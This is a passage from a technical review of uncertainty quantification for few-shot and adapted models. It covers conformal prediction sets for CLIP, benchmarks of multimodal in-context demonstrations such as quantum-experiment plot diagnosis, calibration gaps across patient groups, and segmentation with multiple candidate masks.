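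| Images | 90% | 94%, 4.22 | 90%, 2.85 |
| Images | 80% | 83%, 2.38 | 80%, 1.89 |
| Relations between people, places or things in a sentence | 95% | 100%, 10.00 | 95%, 1.65 |
| Relations | 90% | 94%, 1.84 | 90%, 1.39 |
| Relations | 80% | 83%, 1.25 | 80%, 1.12 |

Full conformal prediction did badly at the 95% target because it set a separate threshold for each class. Sixteen examples are too few for that target, so every prediction set contained all ten labels. With 16 examples, the possible coverage levels are multiples of 1/17, and the lowest one above 90% is 94%. Part of the reduction in set size at the 90% target therefore comes from avoiding this coverage above the target.

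The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds only on average over tasks. A method that covers 100% of cases on half the tasks and 80% on the other half meets a 90% target, but a user with one task cannot tell which coverage applies to it. The new task must also be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, which is hard to check for a task unlike any of them.

*Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) restores the guarantee for each task. Its method uses the other tasks only to choose a network's starting weights, so that a few training steps on a new task lead to small prediction sets. All the calibration data come from the new task. With nine labelled examples, the method trains nine networks, each on eight examples, and scores each example with the network that did not see it. At a 90% target,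 it excludes a candidate label only if the label's lowest score across the nine networks is higher than all nine examples' scores. Unlike full conformal prediction, it does not need new networks for each candidate label.

On a synthetic problem with five classes and nine labelled examples, the prediction sets contained about three labels on average after learning from 100 other tasks, compared with more than four for ordinary cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation used a different kind of classifier, so learning from other tasks may not explain the whole difference. On a problem with two types of radio signal, its sets contained both labels, which made them useless. Both methods that learned from other tasks gave smaller sets, but the one based on Fisch and colleagues' work missed the 90% coverage target on some tasks. The results were similar for pairs of image classes with four labelled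 examples and an 80% target.

Using knowledge from other tasks made the prediction sets smaller on the synthetic problem when the new task had up to 40 labelled examples. With 80 or more, the ordinary conformal methods gave smaller sets, and Park, Cohen and Simeone suggest that this knowledge may then be harmful.

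## Coverage guarantees for image classifiers adapted from few labels

A user who adapts CLIP to a new task needs labelled images both to fit a classifier on the frozen encoder's features and to set the threshold for its prediction sets. The user could instead classify images by class names alone and use all the labels for calibration. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be larger. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) compares the two options on eleven datasets with a 90% coverage target. The average set contained 4.8 classes without adaptation and 2.2 with it.

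A second labelled set would remove the conflict, but collecting one may be unrealistic, for example when a disease is rare (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025, *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*).

### Fitting and calibrating on the same images

Fitting the classifier on all the labelled images and then calibrating it on the same images fails, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a task has two classes with four labelled images each, and the embeddings contain no information about the class. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to every other image regardless of class, and 0.3 to both class names.

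1. Set each class vector to the average of the class's four images and its name. This is the earlier formula for the centre of a class, with κ = 1.
2. Each labelled image is part of its own class vector, so its similarity to that vector is (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.74. Its similarity to the other class vector is (4 × 0.8 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.70.
3. At a temperature of 0.01, this difference gives the image's true label a probability of 0.98, so its score, 1 − p, is 0.02. All eight images have this score, which therefore becomes the threshold for 80% coverage.
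4. A new image is part of neither class vector. Its similarity to both is 0.70, so both labels have a score of 0.5, far above the threshold. The prediction set is empty, and coverage is zero instead of 80%.

Fitting a linear classifier by gradient descent has the same effect, because training raises the probabilities of the true labels for these images. Their scores are then lower than those of new images, so the threshold is too strict. Swapping a new image with a calibration image would change the fitted classifier, so the scores are not exchangeable even if the images are. In *LATA*, Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) call this reuse of labels "double dipping".

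Real embeddings contain information about the class, so the loss of coverage is smaller. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the shortcut on nine medical tasks with 16 labelled images per class. Adaptation raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points and made the sets smaller, but coverage fell below the target.

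### Adaptation with separate calibration data

An earlier study, *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), avoided the conflict by calibrating on separate images. It adapted CLIP with 16 images per class. Two of its four methods fitted a classifier to the embeddings, and the other two adjusted the text prompts. The study also measured the coverage gap, the absolute difference between a class's coverage and the target, averaged over classes.

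The next table shows results for two scores. One is 1 − p, and the other is the cumulative score, which is the running total of probabilities from the top label down. The ranges cover the four methods.

| Test data | Score | Set size: class names only | Set size: adapted | Coverage gap: class names only | Coverage gap: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same eleven datasets as in adaptation | 1 − p | 5.29 | 2.07–2.13 | 0.114 | 0.083–0.088 |
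| Same eleven datasets as in adaptation | Cumulative | 6.98 | 2.87–3.52 | 0.094 | 0.059–0.060 |
| Altered versions of ImageNet | 1 − p | 7.68 | 7.54–8.34 | 0.095 | 0.092–0.094 |
| Altered versions of ImageNet | Cumulative | 19.22 | 16.35–18.51 | 0.085 | 0.083–0.085 |

On the datasets used for adaptation, the prediction sets shrank by about half or more and coverage became more even across classes. For the last two rows, Fillioux and colleagues adapted CLIP to the original ImageNet and tested it on altered versions. The coverage gap barely changed on these versions, and only the cumulative score gave smaller sets with every method.

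Adapted CLIP models also tend to be more overconfident. Their prediction sets can still be smaller, because conformal prediction sets its threshold from the scores, whether or not the probabilities match accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its top label a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is calibrated, but 30% of the true labels have a probability of only 0.3, so a 90% coverage target requires both labels in every set. Suppose adaptation then raises its confidence to 0.99 on every image and its accuracy to 92%. It is now overconfident by seven points, but the top label alone gives 92% coverage, so every set contains one label.

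In this example, higher accuracy makes the sets smaller. Fillioux and colleagues also tested the effect of calibration alone by raising the temperature of several models on ImageNet, which does not change their answers. This lowered CLIP's ECE from 2.7% to 1.6%. Its average set grew from 9.50 to 11.11 labels with the cumulative score but barely changed with 1 − p (3.03 to 3.01).

The cumulative score is sensitive to temperature because flatter probabilities give more weight to the many unlikely labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. If the top label has a probability of 0.94 and a hundred other labels share the remaining 0.06 equally, 16 of them fit below the threshold. But 50 of them fit if the top label has 0.90 and the others share 0.10. Recalculating the threshold evidently offsets only part of this effect.

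Adapted models' smaller prediction sets seem to come mainly from higher accuracy, although Fillioux and colleagues link them to worse calibration. Calibration hardly affects the sets built with the score 1 − p, yet adaptation more than halved their size. In Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu's results on the same eleven datasets, CLIP's accuracy averaged 65.7% with class names alone and 79.9% after fitting to about eight images per class.

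### Improving the scores without fitting a classifier to labels

If the classifier stays unadapted, a user can still improve its probabilities with information from unlabelled images. The first of these methods, Conf-OT, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues developed for CLIP, adjusts the calibration and test images together:

1. Make a table with a row for each class and a column for each image, and fill it with the exponentials of CLIP's scores.
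2. Calculate each class's share of the calibration labels.
3. Rescale the rows so that the class totals match these shares, then rescale the columns so that every image has the same total. Do this three times.
4. Turn each column into probabilities, separate the calibration images from the test images, and apply split conformal prediction.

The repeated rescaling is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which approximately solves an optimal transport problem. Here, the problem is to assign images to classes so that the total similarity is as high as possible while the class shares stay fixed.

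Suppose two images have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.50 for "cat", or odds of 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, and half the calibration labels are cats. Dividing both odds by 4 gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, which average 0.5 and so match the share of cats. Batch calibration would make the same correction here, but would do so whatever the true mix of labels. If 72% of the calibration labels were cats, Conf-OT would leave the probabilities unchanged because they already average 0.72.

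On 15 datasets, Conf-OT reduced the average prediction set from 5.52 to 4.40 labels at a 90% coverage target, and average coverage was 90.0%. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. The adjustment added 1.1 seconds for all 50,000 ImageNet images, without a graphics processor. Calibration used half of each dataset's test images, which is 25,000 labels for ImageNet. Conf-OT still reduced set size when calibration used only 10% of the images, or when test images arrived in batches of 8 or 16.

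Most of the improvement depended on the calibration labels. When Conf-OT assumed that all classes were equally common, the average prediction set still contained 5.32 labels. The method therefore uses the calibration labels, though only their counts. Strictly speaking, this breaks the symmetry that the guarantee needs, because the counts include the calibration images' labels but not the test image's. The effect is small with thousands of calibration labels but could matter more with a few dozen.

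Higher accuracy does not always make the sets smaller. TIM, an older method tested in the same experiments, adjusts the class vectors to make predictions more certain. Its two versions raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but the average set grew to 7.73 labels with one and 8.30 with the other. TIM may have made wrong predictions more certain too.

A variant of TIM did better on medical images. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, adjusted the class vectors using the calibration and test images together. Their objective combines the average entropy of the predictions with a penalty for predicting classes in different proportions from those in the calibration labels. With 16 labelled images per class, the average prediction set on nine medical tasks shrank from 4.00 to 3.30 labels, with 89.8%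 coverage. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points, compared with 16.9 points from fitting a classifier to the labels on the same tasks.

LATA, which Bozorgtabar and colleagues tested on these tasks, makes the predictions for similar images more alike. It connects every image with its nearest neighbours and repeats the update

new pᵢ(c) ∝ qᵢ(c) · exp(γ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ pⱼ(c))

where qᵢ is CLIP's original prediction for image i, pⱼ is the current prediction for neighbour j, and Wᵢⱼ is larger for closer neighbours. The default settings are γ = 0.35 and 15 neighbours. Suppose there are two classes and an image has a probability of 0.5 for one of them, while 15 neighbours at the median distance have 0.9. The first update raises the image's probability to 0.82. LATA reduced set sizes without using the calibration labels to adjust the predictions. But its full score also uses a network that predicts CLIP's errors, and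 training that network takes labelled data from elsewhere.

### Using variation between class descriptions

CLIP's scores also depend on how a user words the class names. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to identify labels that score well only by chance. GPT-4.1 writes several descriptions of each class, and CLIP ranks the classes for an image once with each version. The method calculates how often a label is among the top k. The label's new score, the r-value, is the smallest fraction k/K of the K classes for which this frequency reaches a required level.

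Suppose there are 1,000 classes, ten versions of the descriptions, and a required frequency of 0.9. Label A comes first in six versions and 50th in the other four, while label B always comes third. Label A needs k = 50 and has an r-value of 0.05, while label B needs k = 3 and has an r-value of 0.003, so label B ranks higher. Split conformal prediction then uses the r-values as scores, which preserves the guarantee because the calculation is the same for every image.

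With 1,500 calibration images from ImageNet and a 95% target, Zeng and colleagues got an average of 10.1 labels per set with a single description per class, 6.9 when they averaged the scores over the descriptions, and 5.7 with r-values. Averaging therefore accounted for most of the reduction. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu got an average of 5.5 labels per set on ImageNet with a CLIP model of the same size and no adaptation. They used standard prompt templates and 16,000 calibration images, so the comparison is rough, but well-chosen prompts may achieve much of what r-values add.

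The benefit was also smaller for more accurate models. For SigLIP2-B/32, with 65.6% accuracy, r-values reduced the average set from 19.6 to 13.0 labels. For MobileCLIP2-S4, with 79.5% accuracy, the average fell only from 3.1 to 3.0. Producing the descriptions requires no labels, but r-values do not use labelled images to improve the classifier.

### Refitting for every candidate label

Full conformal adaptation, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed for medical models, applies full conformal prediction to the classifier while the encoders stay frozen. For each candidate label, it refits the class vectors to the labelled images and the test image together, so the test image influences the classifier in the same way as the labelled images do. In the earlier example with uninformative embeddings, adding the new image to class A gives label A a probability of 0.993. The four labelled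 images of class A have the same probability for their own label, and those of class B have 0.91, so the method keeps A. It keeps B for the same reason, and including both labels is the right result because the embeddings contain no information about the class.

On a dataset of 30,000 skin images with 16 classes, refitting by gradient descent would take at least 2.8 seconds per image, or about 23 hours in total. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore replaced it with a formula. The usual loss for N labelled images is

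−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | vᵢ) + (λ/2) Σ_c |w_c − t_c|²

where vᵢ is an image's embedding, w_c a class vector and t_c the embedding of the class name. The logarithm of a probability has two parts: the image's similarity to its class vector, divided by the temperature T, and the logarithm of the sum over all classes. Without the second part, the loss is lowest at

w_c = t_c + (1 / (λNT)) × (sum of the embeddings of class c's images)

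With λ = 1/(NT), each class vector is the class name plus the sum of the class's images, so the name counts as one extra image. The formula leaves out competition between classes, but it took only 30 milliseconds per skin image, or 15 minutes for the whole dataset.

On the nine medical tasks, which had 4 to 19 classes, the prediction sets were nearly 27% smaller than those from class names alone. Average coverage was close to the target, but some datasets missed it, including one on prostate cancer. The unadapted classifier missed the target there too, so refitting was not the cause. The test images came from different patients than the labelled images, and the labelled sets had equal numbers of each class, unlike the test data. Either difference means that the labelled and test data are not exchangeable. Balanced labelled sets are common in few-shot experiments.

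### Full conformal prediction with a thousand classes

Refitting for every label becomes slow when there are many classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 16 labelled images per class, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu estimated that gradient descent would take about 500 seconds per image. They reduced this to about 0.03 seconds in two ways.

First, they avoid testing unlikely labels. The classifier based on class names removes some labels by split conformal prediction with an error rate of 0.5%, using all the labelled images for calibration. Full conformal prediction then tests the rest with an error rate of 9.5%. The true label is missing from the final set only if one of the two steps removes it, so

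P(the set misses the true label) ≤ 0.005 + 0.095 = 0.10

The first step needs at least 199 labelled images to remove anything, but tasks with fewer usually have few classes to remove.

Second, they use a faster classifier based on linear discriminant analysis. Its class vectors are w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c, where μ_c is the average embedding of class c and Σ is the covariance of image embeddings around their class averages. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary a lot. Adding one image changes Σ in a simple way, so a known formula can update the inverse without recalculating it. For N images and embeddings with F dimensions, an update takes about F² operations, compared with NF² + F³ for a new calculation.

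They measure each image's deviation from the embedding of its class name instead of from the class average, which would change with each candidate label. They also add the class name to each average, as in full conformal adaptation. The faster classifier alone reduced the time per ImageNet image to about 0.33 seconds, and removing unlikely labels further reduced it to 0.03 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor.

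The faster classifier loses the exact coverage guarantee because one stabilising term is calculated from the labelled images alone and is not updated when the test image is added. In tests on ten smaller datasets, average coverage was 90.8% both with this approximation and with a full recalculation for every candidate.

### Comparing the approaches

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu also compared these approaches with a method that splits the labels, using half to fit a classifier by gradient descent and the other half to calibrate it. The next table gives averages over eleven datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes, for a medium-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16), 16 labelled images per class and a 90% coverage target. They drew the labelled images 50 times and counted how many runs reached at least 89.5%.

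| Method | Use of the labels | Average coverage | Runs with at least 89.5% coverage | Mean set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | All for calibration | 90.1% | 77.8% | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Conf-OT | All for calibration and class shares | 90.6% | 82.3% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| TIM with class shares | All for calibration and class shares | 90.6% | 80.5% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Split labels | Half for fitting, half for calibration | 90.7% | 77.1% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
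| Full conformal | All for both | 90.1% | 77.6% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Full conformal with unlikely labels removed | All for both | 90.7% | 81.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Fitting a classifier to labelled images shrank the prediction sets much more than adjusting the scores without fitting one. Conf-OT and TIM also need a batch of test images, while the split and full methods can process one image at a time.

Split and full conformal prediction had the same mean set size, but they used different classifiers. When Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu used the discriminant classifier for both, the mean set size was 2.7 with split and 2.2 with full conformal prediction. Using every label for both training and calibration therefore helps, but here it only made up for the discriminant classifier being weaker than the one trained by gradient descent. With 16 labels per class, splitting them is a reasonable choice and keeps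 the exact guarantee.

Full conformal prediction produced more single-label sets than splitting the labels did (69.3% compared with 64.0%), but its sets were larger on difficult images. Fitting the classifier to a wrong candidate label makes that label look more plausible, so several wrong labels can pass the test when the image is ambiguous. On ImageNet with a 95% target, the version that removes unlikely labels averaged 5.7 labels per set, compared with 4.2 for splitting the labels and 5.5 for using class names alone.

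That version also reached 89.5% coverage in more runs than the split method did, partly because its cautious limit on the combined error raises average coverage. Without this step, full conformal prediction reached 89.5% about as often as the split method. Its coverage varied less between runs, but its average was also closer to 90%.

With four labelled images per class, full conformal prediction with unlikely labels removed had an average coverage of only 88.2% on ten datasets, and 27% of runs reached 89.5%. Recalculating fully for every candidate label gave 88.3%, so the method's approximation is not the main cause of the shortfall. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu do not explain it. An exactly symmetric method cannot average less than its target on exchangeable data, so the experiment probably violated exchangeability. One possible reason is that they kept the class proportions of each labelled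 sample the same as in the dataset. If every class has exactly four labelled images, adding a new image to its true class always gives that class five, which makes the new image systematically different from most of the others. One extra image matters more when a class has four than when it has 16, which would explain why the shortfall disappeared with more labels.

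## Demonstrations that contain images

A classifier fitted to CLIP's features reduces the labelled images to one vector per class. A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, can instead take the labelled images in its prompt and compare the new image with each of them. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, alternate images and labels:

[image 1, "Age: 25", image 2, "Age: 61", …, query image, question about the last image]

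An image encoder turns each picture into a series of vectors, and the language model processes them in sequence with the text.

Demonstrations that contain images can fail in ways that text demonstrations cannot. The encoder may lose the detail that determines the label, such as the spacing of the waves in a plot. The model must also match each label to the right image and work out which images resemble the query in the relevant way. A model that describes single images well may still fail at this.

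### Reading plots from quantum experiments

*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on plots that physicists use to tune quantum computers. The "calibration" in the benchmark's name means adjusting laboratory equipment. The study measures whether the models' answers are right, but not their confidence.

The benchmark has 243 samples from 22 kinds of experiment. In the diagnosis task, the model must choose a status for the experiment, such as "success" or "no signal". The prompt describes the experiment and the possible statuses, and the version with demonstrations adds one labelled plot for each status.

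Demonstrations raised the diagnosis accuracy of all seven closed models by 15 to 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 60.5% to 89.4%. These models also improved on the other two tasks Cao and colleagues tested with demonstrations, explaining a result and reading values from a plot. Among ten open models, Gemma-4-31B gained 23.9 points on diagnosis and InternVL3-38B gained 14.8, but the other eight got worse. Qwen3.5-9B fell by 18.4 points, from 52.3% to 33.9%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B fell by 13.2.

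Cao and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations on four kinds of experiment with five statuses each. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy of a model that copies the status of a random demonstration, if one of the demonstrations always has the right status.

| Demonstrations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-9B | Kimi-VL-A3B | Random copying |
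|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 49.2% | 31.7% | 20.6% | – |
| 1 | 82.0% | 69.3% | 44.4% | 64.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 72.5% | 35.4% | 46.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 77.2% | 26.5% | 29.6% | 33% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 80.4% | 22.8% | 26.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 20% |

One demonstration helped every model, but Qwen3.5-9B did worse with three than with none. Cao and colleagues conclude that having too many images cannot fully explain the decline, because other models improve with the same prompts and using fewer images does not eliminate it.

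With two or more demonstrations, Kimi-VL's accuracy is close to that of random copying. This suggests that it uses the statuses in the prompt but cannot tell which plot matches the query. If so, its high score with one demonstration is not evidence that it understood the plot, because it had only one demonstration to copy from. Copying could also explain part of Gemini's jump with one demonstration, but not its 84.7% with five.

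The strong results may still overstate how well the models learn to diagnose experiments. Simulations produced 186 of the 243 samples, and plots with the same status may look very similar. A model that compares images well could then succeed by finding the closest match.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic plots and tested it on kinds of experiment absent from training. Its diagnosis accuracy without demonstrations rose from 61.1% to as much as 70.6%. With demonstrations, accuracy rose from 37.3% to at most 42.1%, but training on prompts that contained demonstrations lowered it to 32.5%.

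Of the models' wrong diagnoses, 85% called a failed experiment a success. In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly judged that the curve fitted to some scattered points was unreliable. But when asked separately to diagnose the same plot, it answered "success" because the fitted curves crossed. Measuring the models' confidence would show whether they assign lower probabilities to wrong diagnoses like these than to correct ones.

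### Learning which images to show

Choosing the nearest neighbours of a query, a common rule for text demonstrations, can fill the prompt with near-copies of one picture. Lee and colleagues train a small network to choose a more useful set by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards:

1. Start with the query image and its nearest neighbour in the pool.
2. The network takes the embeddings of the query and the images chosen so far, and outputs a search vector.
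3. Add the image in the pool whose embedding is closest to the search vector.
4. Ask the multimodal model for its answer with the old set and with the new one. The reward is the reduction in error. If the error in a person's age falls from 9 years to 6, the reward is 3, before scaling.
5. Repeat until the set is complete.

During training, the network sometimes picks a random image near the search vector to explore alternatives. Nearest-neighbour selection is the special case where the search vector is always the query's own embedding.

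The tests used Gemma 3 4B and five tasks with numerical answers. The table gives the average absolute error, so lower is better.

| Task | No demonstrations | Nearest neighbours: 1, 4, 16 | Learned selection: 1, 4, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 6.10 | 5.98, 7.27, 7.60 | 5.90, 6.27, 6.64 |
| Quality of ordinary photographs | 0.42 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.51 |
| Quality of artificially distorted photographs | 0.94 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.79, 0.84 |
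| Beauty of photographs | 1.32 | 1.20, 0.98, 0.86 | 1.20, 1.06, 0.98 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.59 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.44 | 0.55, 0.62, 0.75 |

Learned selection did better than nearest neighbours on age and image quality, but worse on attractiveness and, with four or more images, on beauty. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that factual tasks benefit from varied examples, which cover the full range of the scale, whereas subjective tasks benefit more from similar examples. However, the quality scores for ordinary photographs also come from human ratings, so image quality is not a purely factual task.

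They call learned selection "strictly necessary" for the best results on factual tasks. On age, though, both methods gave a larger error with four or more images than with none, so one image or none would be better. The clearest benefit was on distorted photographs, where one learned demonstration reduced the error from 0.94 to 0.76.

The order of the images still mattered. Shuffling the eight chosen images lowered the error on attractiveness from 0.67 to 0.53 but raised it on ordinary photographs from 0.51 to 0.59. The learned order was no better overall than a random one, but changes of 16% to 21% are too large to call the results nearly identical and the model robust to order, as Lee and colleagues do.

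The selections also did not help every model. With four demonstrations, the network trained on Gemma's errors reduced the age error of Qwen2.5 7B to 5.58, compared with 6.54 for nearest neighbours. But it gave InternVL2-8B, a model from 2024, an error of 10.62, compared with 7.38 for nearest neighbours. A network trained on InternVL2's own errors gave 8.87, which was still worse than nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues measured the error of single answers, so their results do not show whether better demonstrations make a model's uncertainty more reliable.

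### Confidence for different groups of patients

Majority-label bias also occurs with images. *BiasICL* (2025) reports it in three commercial models tested on detecting malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs. The choice of patients for the demonstrations can also affect fairness. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that the usual selection rules produce demographically unbalanced sets, and that a method designed for fairness reduced differences between gender, racial and ethnic groups.

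Measurements of confidence are scarcer. Shen, Szeto and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, describe their study as the first to examine calibration across patient groups in this setting. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, demonstrations from four patients and then an image from a new patient, together with the patient's sex or age group. Confidence was the normalised probability of the predicted label. They calculated ECE for each group and took the gap between groups:

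gap = |ECE of group A − ECE of group B|

Their remedy, CALIN, extends the content-free correction of Zhao and colleagues. It needs no labels beyond the demonstrations:

1. Ask the question without an image or any patient details, for example whether "an arbitrary fundus" (the back of the eye) shows glaucoma. Divide 1 by each label's probability to get a weight u for that label.
2. Ask again for each group, for example about an arbitrary fundus of a man, and calculate the group's weights s in the same way.
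3. Combine the two, where α is the largest difference between s and u over all groups and labels: c = u + (s − u) · exp(−|s − u| / (√α + 1))
4. Multiply the label probabilities for a real image by the weights c, then apply the softmax formula to the results.

Suppose the model assigns "Positive" a probability of 0.4 on the general question and 0.25 on the question about men. The weights u are 2.5 for "Positive" and 1.67 for "Negative", and the weights s are 4 and 1.33. If α is 1.5, the combined weights are 3.26 and 1.38. If the model then assigns "Negative" a probability of 0.8 for a man's image, the resulting confidence is 0.61.

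The next table shows the results before and after the correction. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Gap by sex | Gap by age (under 60, 60 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma in retinal photographs | 78.3% → 78.6% | 19.1% → 6.0% | 4.8 → 1.5 | 19.4 → 9.5 |
| Malignant skin lesions | 74.8% → 74.8% | 23.7% → 2.7% | 5.0 → 4.4 | 30.3 → 3.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | 66.4% → 68.6% | 28.1% → 17.1% | 4.9 → 3.7 | 23.3 → 1.6 |

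The original gaps by age are too large to be due to chance. The gaps by sex are less certain because sampling error alone could produce a difference of about five points in the glaucoma test, which had 118 men and 246 women. On the chest X-rays, the correction nearly closed the age gap but left an ECE of 17.1%, so the model's confidence remained unreliable.

A small gap in ECE between groups can also hide large errors, because ECE ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. Suppose confidence is 0.75 for every patient, while accuracy is 90% for younger patients and 60% for older ones. Confidence is then 15 points too low for the younger patients and 15 points too high for the older ones, so each group has an ECE of 15% and the gap is zero. If the groups are equally large, the overall ECE is also zero, because average accuracy is 75%. Reporting each group's average confidence and accuracy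 would reveal these errors.

The softmax in the last step may account for part of the improvement. If the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on the questions without an image, there is no bias to correct and every weight is 2. The softmax then turns even a probability of 1 into a confidence of 0.88. Lowering confidence this way helps an overconfident model whether or not it treats groups differently.

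On the skin images, the general weights alone lowered ECE only from 23.7% to 22.6%. The group weights alone lowered it to 14.1% but also reduced accuracy to 64.9%. The combination did much better than either, although each combined weight lies between the corresponding general and group weights. This can happen if one set corrects too little and the other too much. But the formula for combining them is fixed in advance rather than fitted to labelled data, so it may balance them less well with another model. A reviewer asked for tests on more models, which Shen and colleagues left to future work.

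### Several outlines from the same examples

In image segmentation, the answer is a mask that marks which pixels belong to a structure, such as a tumour. Experts often draw different masks for the same image, and a single predicted mask can hide that disagreement. *Tyche* (Rakic, Wong and colleagues, 2024) takes 16 example images with their masks and returns several possible masks for a new image. It is a specialised network with 1.7 million weights, trained on many medical tasks, not a prompted language model. It can handle a new task without retraining.

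The main version receives a different random noise image for each mask it should produce. During training, the network outputs eight masks, and the loss counts only the one closest to an expert's mask:

loss = min over k of the difference between mask k and the expert's mask

When two experts disagree, this loss lets one candidate mask match the first expert and another match the second, whereas a single mask would have to compromise between them. A second version takes an existing network that returns one mask and runs it several times, each time with a different alteration to the new image and the examples, such as blurring.

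To compare the predicted masks with those of the annotators, Rakic and colleagues use the generalized energy distance:

D² = 2 E[d(p, p̂)] − E[d(p, p′)] − E[d(p̂, p̂′)]

Here d is a distance between two masks, p and p′ are random draws from the annotators' masks, and p̂ and p̂′ are random draws from the model's. Suppose half the annotators draw a small mask, half draw a large one, and the distance between the two masks is 0.4. Two random draws then differ by 0.2 on average. A model that returns both masks equally often scores 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A model that always returns the small mask is just as far from the annotators on average, but scores 0.4 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 because its masks do not vary.

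Rakic and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can reward too much variety. If all annotators agree, a model that always returns the same mask at a distance of 0.2 from theirs scores 0.4. A model whose masks are all at a distance of 0.3, but differ from each other by 0.4 on average, gets a better score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though its masks are worse.

The network had not seen the test data in training. The table compares the main version of Tyche with the best of three models trained on each dataset, and with SAM, an interactive model that received simulated clicks. Lower values are better.

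| Images | Tyche | Best model trained on the dataset | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, a part of the brain | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Lung nodules | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Prostate, first task | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Prostate, second task | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Retina | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Tyche came close to the specialised models on the prostate tasks and did better on the retina, but was clearly worse on the hippocampus. Only two people annotated each retinal image, which is too few to show how opinions are distributed.

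Rakic and colleagues also reported the Dice score of the best of the eight masks. The Dice score is twice the area where two masks overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. On lung nodules, Tyche scored 0.91, compared with 0.67 for a similar network that returns one mask. The best-mask score is relevant for a doctor who will choose among the candidates, but the comparison gives Tyche eight attempts and the other network only one.

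Neither measure directly tests calibration. If a system is calibrated, about three quarters of experts would include the areas that appear in six of its eight masks. The training loss does not require this. If nine in ten experts prefer the small mask and the rest prefer the large one, a set with one small and seven large masks has the same loss as a set with seven small and one large, because both contain a match for every expert.

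The choice of examples adds uncertainty. Rakic and colleagues drew five sets of examples for each image and averaged the scores, so these results do not show how much the masks would change with another set. A doctor who has only one set of 16 examples could mistake agreement among the eight masks for certainty about the outline.
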